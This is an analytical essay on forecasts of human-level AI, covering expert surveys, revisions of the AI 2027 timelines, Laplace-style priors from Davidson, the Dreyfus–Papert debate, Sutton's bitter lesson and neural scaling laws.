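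AI Impacts gave each person one of the two questions at random, so no one had to contradict themselves. Because the assignment was random, the gap probably comes from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups. One possible cause is that people given the occupations question had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey are not sure why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording play a part.

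Earlier summaries usually led with the HLMI date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents. A combined date for the 2023 survey would fall between 2047 and 2116. Combining the answers seems fairer than choosing one question, but the average of two inconsistent answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

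Because the gap is so large, the surveys are poor evidence for any particular year. They are better evidence that opinion changed, since both dates became much earlier in surveys after 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks its panellists to predict what the panel will say, to avoid disputes over whether a vaguely described future has arrived. One Institute report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, and the Institute corrected it after readers objected. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the revised text says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that events most closely match a "rapid" scenario.

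An expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may put the chance of rapid progress at some other figure. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. That expert should expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 3). Another expert could give the same answer because they are certain that the panel will split 23% to 77%.

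### Who answered

The largest drop in the AI Impacts series came between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents, who had published at two major conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues, according to AI Impacts. People who publish at the four added venues might expect HLMI sooner. If so, the average would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind.

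Some evidence suggests that the change was mostly real. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions were nearly identical to those in earlier rounds. Forecasts for many narrower achievements also moved earlier. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. This cannot rule out a difference between venues, but the 2024 round again drew on six venues, and the HLMI date still moved another five years earlier.

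The 2024 sample has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. People who didn't reply may hold different views. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as their public statements suggest, including more of them would have made the forecast date earlier. But their careers, and often their shares, depend on fast progress, so the earlier date would not clearly have been more accurate.

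The survey's answers were also more than 18 months old when "2042" appeared in newspapers in September 2026. Respondents gave them before any of the systems of 2025 and 2026 were released.

### What came out between the surveys

If new methods drive forecasts, the predicted dates should move after important advances. The table lists changes in the forecasts alongside some of the systems that appeared in the same period.

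| Period | Systems | Change in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | GPT-3 (2020) | Every task 1 or 2 years earlier; every occupation about 28 years later |
| 2022 to October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Every task 12 or 13 years earlier; every occupation 48 years earlier |
| October 2023 to December 2024 | First reasoning models | Every task 5 years earlier; every occupation 18 years earlier |
| 2025 | Stronger reasoning models | AI Futures Project's dates later |
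| January to April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Kokotajlo's automated coder more than a year earlier |
| August to November 2026 | Unreleased models at Anthropic | AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher at least a year earlier |

GPT-3 fits poorly with the idea that methods drive forecasts. It showed that a large language model could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, with no further training, and many people now regard it as a turning point. Yet two years after its release, researchers gave almost the same date for HLMI as in 2016, and a much later date for automating all occupations.

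ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the next survey recorded the largest shift in the series. ChatGPT used a model descended from GPT-3, with further training for conversation, so the basic method was not new. Perhaps many researchers took language models seriously only once they could talk to one, or perhaps they were responding to GPT-4, a much more capable model released in March 2023. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations because both systems came out between the same two rounds.

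Reasoning models more plausibly represent a change in method. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, three months before the latest survey. The HLMI date moved by five years in that survey, less than it had after ChatGPT. But many respondents could not have known by December how much the new approach would achieve, and AI Impacts has not published a later round that would show their views once they knew.

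Forecasts also moved later while systems were improving. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist, as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year because they had realised how uneven AI performance was. On Metaculus, the date for "weakly general" AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although benchmark scores kept rising. The Institute's experts gave a later date in spring 2026 than AI Impacts' respondents had given in 2024, even though they had seen another sixteen months of progress and their milestone did not require robots.

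These cases are compatible with rational forecasting. A forecast date should move when progress is faster or slower than expected. A forecaster who expected scores to rise by 30 points and sees them rise by 20 should choose a later date, even though the systems have improved. A new model can also reveal new weaknesses. If it wins mathematics competitions but cannot manage a week's office work, people may conclude that the competitions measured less than they had thought.

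Forecasts are loosely connected to advances, and the connection seems to depend more on demonstrations that surprise researchers than on the methods themselves. The evidence can't support much more than that, because there are only four survey rounds and many systems appeared between each round and the next.

### A poll that asked about breakthroughs

The Cybernews poll asked when human-level AI will arrive and, unlike most surveys, whether it would take a fundamental breakthrough. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

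Of the 103 respondents, 66% thought AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Only 3.9% thought it was impossible. Yet 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought present methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

At least 19 people gave both answers, since 54 thought a breakthrough was necessary and only 35 were outside the group who thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years. Anyone who thinks AGI already exists has little reason to say it still needs a breakthrough, so most of the 19 presumably expect the breakthrough to come soon, as Hassabis does.

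The poll's percentages may be well off for the field as a whole, because only 103 people responded and anyone who had contributed to a paper or preprint on AI could qualify. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and an online poll by a news site is probably not random. The overlap is more certain than the percentages because it follows from the answers the respondents gave.

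### Did Kokotajlo move to 2034?

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, October 2026) presented Kokotajlo as having moved his AGI forecast seven years later. The article dates the change to January 2026, and by October that forecast was badly out of date.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI systems take over coding and AI research in 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. Voss's article treats 2027 as Kokotajlo's median, which exaggerates how far his forecast moved.

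The January revision moved the forecasts later. According to tportal, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, the group now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. The 2034 date was therefore not a forecast for human-level AGI. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

By April Kokotajlo had changed direction, and he and his colleagues moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Much of their evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought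 an automated coder would need from three years to one.

By a rough calculation, these changes shorten the forecast by two years, with three quarters of the reduction coming from the faster doubling. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 4,000 times as long, which takes about 12 doublings. That is 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 48 months at 4 months per doubling. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings and, at the faster rate, brings the total to about 42 months.

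Simple doubling of the time horizon would still not produce an automated coder until late 2029. The group's own model gives an earlier date partly because it allows for AI speeding up AI research. The required horizon is also close to a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what it was, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They turned to estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers and to AI companies' revenue, and their dates became slightly earlier again.

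The largest revision came on 10 November, less than a month after Voss's article. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues now all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Before this revision, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

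This is an unusually large change for people who had revised their forecasts three months earlier, and one report was the biggest reason for it. METR itself considered any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace unsurprising. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Several of its methods point to 2027 or 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. Zvi agrees that progress is speeding up, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

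### How short-range forecasts turned out

Forecasts for the next year or two can be scored long before a forecast for 2042. They are useful partly because they show whether people with short timelines understand the technology better than people with long ones.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly better predictions for 2025 than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that it will take decades. Two such people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about whether higher scores will lead to large changes in the world, in which case predicting the scores well would support neither timeline.

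In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In April, it had asked its panel to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the forecasters' starting point of 1.5 hours.

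Some of the caution came from the experts' longer forecast, in which the horizon reached eight hours only in 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, yet the experts allowed at least three years, or about two and a half years per doubling. Unless different people determined the two medians, the experts expected the trend to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow to about a quarter of its pace. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

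Portfolio reports similar differences across the Institute's wider set of questions. The public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of those questions, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

Specialists in AI acceleration were surprised too. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

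Other data from the same months fell short of the bold forecasts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on real research tasks than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario suggests, and that the gap is growing. He relies mainly on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, double the 23% in March but still less than half.

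Naam and METR could both be right. They looked at different companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data. They also measured different things, and AI could greatly speed up a laboratory by doing many short tasks quickly while still failing at most long ones. But Naam's evidence is a serious problem for forecasts that infer what AI can do at work directly from the length of benchmark tasks, as Kokotajlo's did in April.

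In January, *AI 2027*'s lead author thought that events were running behind the scenario. In November, he and his colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it, while Naam argued that AI's performance on real research was falling further behind.

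## What do failed forecasts and early successes tell us about the future?

Two common arguments about the future of AI start from something true about the past, but each also needs a premise that people seldom state. The first is that forecasts of human-level AI have always been wrong, so today's will be wrong too. The second is that AI has improved so much that further progress of the same kind will take it to human level.

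### The argument from past failure

Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong. But to conclude from this that today's forecasts are wrong, one must assume that they share whatever made the earlier ones fail.

The record of failed forecasts would look the same however close human-level AI was. If it arrives in 2042, then at the end of 2041 every forecast that has come due will have failed, and sceptics will have a longer list of failures than ever. Forecasts can also be wrong by being too late: a forecast of 2042 could be wrong because human-level AI arrives in 2032.

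The famous failed forecasts are a selected sample too, because people tend to quote bold claims and forget cautious ones, which are hard to refute. Muehlhauser found a cautious forecast in a 1960 paper by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who thought computers would work in partnership with people before they could do much alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The usual lists of failed forecasts also omit those that were too cautious, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who appear to have underestimated recent progress on benchmarks.

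The failed forecasts were not all independent. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. They had all seen the same few programs. Many later forecasters relied on the same trends in computing power. Dozens of failed forecasts may therefore rest on just two failed ideas, that heuristic search would extend to everything and that fast enough hardware would lead to the necessary software.

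Conditions have also changed. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that Minsky bet on. But optimists have always been able to say that conditions were changing. At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told the sceptical John Pierce that his picture of computing was "static" and rested partly on obsolete practices. McCarthy was right about that, but Pierce's doubts were still justified.

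A change in conditions matters only if it removes the cause of the earlier failures. Simon and his colleagues were wrong because they assumed that methods that solved easy problems would need only moderate extension to solve hard ones. Their failure counts against any forecast today that depends on the same assumption, but it is little evidence about forecasts with a different basis.

### Seventy years without success

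The long wait for human-level AI is itself evidence, regardless of what anyone forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns a run of failures into a probability. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, treated every possible value of that chance as equally likely at the start, and then updated on the record of sunrises. After n failures in a row, his rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the count began.

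The record of failure alone does not imply that human-level AI will never arrive. If we treat each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another failure next year is then 71/72. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Over fifty years it is 1 − 71/121, or about 41%.

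This calculation starts with too high a probability of success, since hardly any ambitious technology arrives in its first year of research. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by Laplace's rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's approach but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. To choose a more sensible starting chance, he looked at other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had tried to build, and at inventions that transformed work and society. He favoured a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 near the middle.

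Davidson preferred a version in which the chance of success in the first year is 1/X. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next k years is then k/(X + n + k − 1). Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026. The last column assumes that serious work began only with AlexNet in 2012, which gives 14 failures instead of 70.

| Chance given to the first year | Work began in 1956 | Work began in 2012 |
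|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Unless the starting estimate of the yearly chance of success is very high, it affects the current estimate far more than the failures do. Seventy years of failure reduce a yearly chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but they reduce 1/300 only to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. The record should greatly change the forecast of someone who expected quick success in 1956, but hardly change that of someone who expected a long effort. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AGI very low odds in the near future must be relying mostly on a belief that it was extremely hard from the start, because the failures alone cannot justify such low odds.

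### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a strange unit for counting trials, because AI research uses far more people and computers in a year now than it did in 1956. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

Suppose total research effort doubled every ten years from 1956 to 2026 and will quadruple in the next ten. If each 1% increase counts as a trial, a doubling contains about 70 trials, so there have been about 490 failures and there will be about 140 more trials. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 − 491/631, or 22%, chance of success in the next decade, compared with 12% when each year counts as a trial. The chance rises only because growth speeds up. If effort doubled again instead, the next decade would contain about one-eighth of all the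 trials, just as it contains one-eighth of the years, and the chance would stay near 12%.

Davidson expected researcher numbers and computing power to grow unusually fast, so both alternatives raised his estimates. These are his figures for AGI by the end of 2036, calculated from the end of 2020 with a 1956 start.

| What counts as a trial | First-year chance 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
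| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined these approaches, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. These figures are now out of date even by his own method, because much of the growth he expected has happened, and the method counts each increase that did not produce AGI as another failure.

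Davidson chose the weights by intuition and presented the result as a starting point to update with other evidence. He asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI did not yet exist. His estimate therefore leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2022, Epoch AI thought this omission made the near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it could easily make them too low. The count of failures also depends on how AGI is defined. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks that AGI arrived with the first language models, would say the run of failures ended years ago.

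Past failed forecasts are therefore a reason to start with a modest probability and to have some distrust of confident dates, but they don't show that human-level AI is far away.

### The first-step fallacy

People who argue from AI's successes usually assume that easy and hard tasks lie on one continuous path, so a method that can do the easy ones will, with enough work, do the hard ones. The first-step fallacy is to infer from a method's early success that continuing with it will reach the final goal. In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. The phrase was in use by 1982, when it appeared in a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes.

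Machine translation began well. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced each word with its equivalent in another language. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel recalled the feeling that a working system was "just around the corner", because researchers had solved so many problems so quickly. But they had solved the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

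Suppose good translation requires solving 100 problems, and researchers solve 80 in the first year. At that rate, the last 20 should take three months. If each is fifty times as hard as the average of the first 80, they will take twelve and a half years. If one of them needs an idea that nobody has had, we can't estimate how long they will take from the rate of progress on the first 80.

Bar-Hillel understood this but still repeated a forecast that proved too optimistic. In 1959 he mocked a claim that a machine would soon read a whole printed page at a glance, then passed on an estimate that a reliable print reader was five years away. Six years later, Dreyfus noted that there was still no versatile machine of this kind.

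In his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Dreyfus applied the point to AI as a whole. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He also considered a less drastic possibility, that intelligence is like speed. A spacecraft can always go a little faster, but each increase takes more energy as it approaches the speed of light. Someone who sees progress slowing down therefore has to decide whether further progress with the same approach is getting harder or has become impossible.

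Dreyfus also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who could extract mercury from what looked like dirt and spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Chemistry cannot do this, but physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other metals with nuclear reactions. People have also reached the moon, the goal in his other example. In both cases the goal was achievable and the method was wrong, so the examples illustrate the stage view better than the idea that AI is impossible. By 2012 Dreyfus was saying that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. That is hard to reconcile with his 1967 remark that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour.

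Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, revived the argument in 2021, after deep learning had replaced symbolic AI. The first of her four common fallacies about AI was the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She argued that people see a program do something remarkable in one area and assume the field has moved closer to general intelligence. In her view, common sense has repeatedly been the unexpected obstacle. She wrote before ChatGPT, and systems that can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss a poem are harder to dismiss as narrow. Her logical point still holds, because AI systems could also stop gaining new abilities before they can do everything people can.

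The inference is fallacious, but its conclusion may still be true. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds. It was a first step towards flying across the Atlantic, which two pilots did nonstop in 1919, but propellers and wings could never have reached the moon. Anyone in 1903 could have known this, because both need air to push against and space has none. AI has no comparable theory of where its methods stop working, so neither optimists nor critics can show how far those methods will go.

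### Dreyfus against Papert

Dreyfus warned against extrapolation, and he also divided intelligent activity into four areas to try to predict exactly where the methods of the 1960s would fail.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, easy proofs | Good |
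| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, hard proofs | Slight |
| Everyday, informal activity | Riddles, natural language, recognising varied patterns | None |

Dreyfus based these areas on what people seem to do when they solve problems. A chess player quoted by Simon first noticed that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". He argued that zeroing in draws on a vague awareness of the whole board, which is missing from a program that examines possibilities one at a time. Programs did well where counting out was enough, but failed where the number of possibilities became too large.

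Dreyfus also argued that researchers had misread their successes. The Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems, but a later program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without them. The Logic Theorist's success was therefore poor evidence that heuristics were the key to harder thinking.

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, was furious. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed. For instance, Dreyfus had argued that a computer could not interpret a sentence because each word's meaning depends on the other words, whose meanings are equally unsettled. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Transformers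 now do something loosely similar when they use context to interpret words.

The distinction between simple and complex formal problems was also weak. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep. Papert calculated that with only five options at each move, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, so a computer that checked a million a second would need three years to choose one move. Checkers programs played well without checking every possibility, so Dreyfus had not shown that chess was a different kind of problem.

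Papert's complaint about computer size has aged best. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the feeble machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, and never asked what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert distinguished four barriers that could hold a project back:

- Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do.
- Theory barriers are gaps in what researchers know.
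- Economic barriers are shortages of money and computing power.
- People barriers are shortages of researchers with the right knowledge.

He thought most of what Dreyfus saw as the first kind belonged to the last two. An intelligent machine would need a great deal of knowledge, so it would have to be a large system, and the experiments Dreyfus criticised had been tiny.

Papert also denied that AI was stagnating. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That was a fair defence of the sentence but not of his larger argument, which used those programs' poor play as evidence that the limit was near. Papert thought that outsiders mistook a maturing field for a stagnant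 one. He pointed out that early aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later contributors might be metallurgists who could do neither.

A year later, in *Perceptrons*, Papert and Minsky dismissed deeper networks based on intuition, which is close to the mistake Papert had accused Dreyfus of making.

Nearly fifty years later, Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report expecting to side with Dreyfus's critics. Instead, he found its critique of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and thought AI researchers had often misrepresented it. He admitted that he could not know how he would have judged it without hindsight. He also read Dreyfus generously, taking "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the day. Parts of the report support this reading, but Dreyfus wrote in its summary that significant progress in the two harder areas must wait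 for "computers of an entirely different sort".

Taken literally, that was wrong. Ordinary digital computers now beat the best human players at chess and Go. In a set of lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four fields Dreyfus had called stagnant (games, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving) and claimed that neural networks outperformed people in all but problem solving. That claim is sweeping, especially for translation. But problem solving looks less like an exception since July 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

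The way computers succeeded partly supports Dreyfus. AlphaGo's combination of trained networks and tree search is much like what he called zeroing in followed by counting out. He was right that search with handwritten heuristics lacked something, and he described the gap quite well, but he wrongly concluded that digital computers could not fill it. People who think they have found a gap in deep learning today could also be right about the gap and make the same mistake about whether computers can fill it.

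### How to recognise a real first step

Early success is weak evidence that a method will lead to human-level AI, because methods that later get stuck can also do well at first. Suppose a new method has a 20% chance of leading to human-level AI, and that 90% of methods that lead there would succeed on easy tasks, but so would 60% of those that get stuck. Success on easy tasks then raises the chance from 20% to only 27% (0.18 out of 0.66). Passing a test that 80% of the methods that lead there would pass, but only 20% of those that get stuck, would raise it from 20% to 50% (0.16 out of 0.32). These percentages are invented, but they show why it helps to look for results that would be surprising if the method were about to get stuck.

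Success on tasks that nobody prepared the system for is one such result. The programs of the 1960s mostly failed this test. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion but could do nothing else. Daniel Bobrow's program, which Papert described, solved algebra problems written in English by treating every story it received as a description of an algebraic relationship. Language models do much better, since they attempt many kinds of requests that their developers never anticipated. But their training text is so large that it is often hard to tell whether a task is new to them. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new when the models attempted them, so the models could not simply have recalled the answers. The models' scores are weaker evidence of breadth, because models have had a great deal of practice in mathematics.

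Gains that researchers predict in advance are better evidence than gains they explain afterwards. Gelernter's confident forecast about number theory failed within three years, while scaling laws have allowed developers to predict some properties of larger models before training them. But a predictable trend can still end, just as a steady climb up a tree ends at the top. Successful predictions are most useful when they concern something close to human-level AI, such as whether a system can do a month of unfamiliar office work without help, rather than its score on another test of the same kind.

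A third sign is how well the method extends to harder tasks. In 1956, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus complained that nine years of work had produced little more than programs that played badly on a full-sized board. Newell and Simon met a similar problem when they compared their General Problem Solver with a person working on the same logic exercise. The person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program couldn't do, so Newell and Simon suggested giving it "a little continuous hindsight". Dreyfus compared this fix to the circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to their model of the planets to make it fit their observations.

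Aircraft designers met many obstacles and still succeeded, so obstacles alone do not show that a method is failing. It matters more whether each solution helps with many tasks or only with the one that prompted it. If every new task needs its own solution, the method probably contributes less to the results than its builders think. By this standard, deep learning has a much better record than the programs Dreyfus criticised, because the same kind of network and the same learning procedure work for speech, images, games and text. Continual learning and long tasks, two of the weaknesses Hassabis listed, are a fair test of whether that record will last.

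Success so far therefore justifies expecting further gains on tasks like those a method already handles, and evidence of these three kinds can justify expecting more. How much more depends partly on the starting probability. Laplace's rule gave a 12% chance of success in the ten years after 2026, and Davidson's middle value for the first year gave about 3%. To raise 12% to 50%, the evidence from present systems would have to be about seven times as likely if human-level AI is coming within ten years as if it is not. To raise 3% to 50%, it would have to be about 37 times as likely. Anyone who starts from one of these figures and expects human-level AI by 2036 is claiming to have evidence that strong.

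## Is scaling up deep learning enough?

People who think scaling up deep learning is enough have evidence the symbolic programmers of the 1960s lacked. One basic design, a layered network that learns by back-propagation, now handles text, speech, pictures, games and mathematics, and its errors have fallen along smooth curves as developers added computing power. The strongest version of their view accepts that today's models have faults, but holds that these resemble the ones that larger models and better training have already reduced. If so, developers need more computers, better training tasks and a great deal of engineering, but no discovery on the scale of back-propagation.

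### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computing power. He thought AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method and far more computation.

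His examples come from four fields. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, trained neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features their designers had chosen.

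Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A handwritten rule about chess openings doesn't improve with more computation, but a search program can look further ahead and a learning program can train on more examples. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that seemed to keep improving however much computation became available.

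He chose these examples knowing who had won, and each field had clear targets to search for or plenty of examples to learn from. The price argument also explains only part of recent growth. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra, according to *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Much of that increase came from higher spending, which cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

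In the essay, Sutton argues that general methods beat built-in knowledge. People often cite it in support of the sufficiency view, but he doesn't claim that present methods are enough, and the next advance could be another general method. He doubts that language models are the right method. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people write, have no real goals, and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. This is consistent with the essay, where he wrote that he wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

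One can fairly reply that language models are a triumph for Sutton's lesson, because nobody wrote their grammar rules. But they learn from text that records what people have already discovered, so both readings have some merit. Sutton would prefer reinforcement learning, which he has spent his career on, and developers have since made it a large part of how they train language models.

### What the scaling laws measure

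A year after Sutton's essay, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the benefits of scale in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss falls as a power law as its size, training data or computing power grows, meaning that each tenfold increase divides the avoidable error by the same factor. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Design details, such as the network's width or depth, made little difference within broad limits.

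Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word), take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so confident correct predictions make it small.
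- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure how "My sister's name is" will continue.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. A sets how large this loss is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

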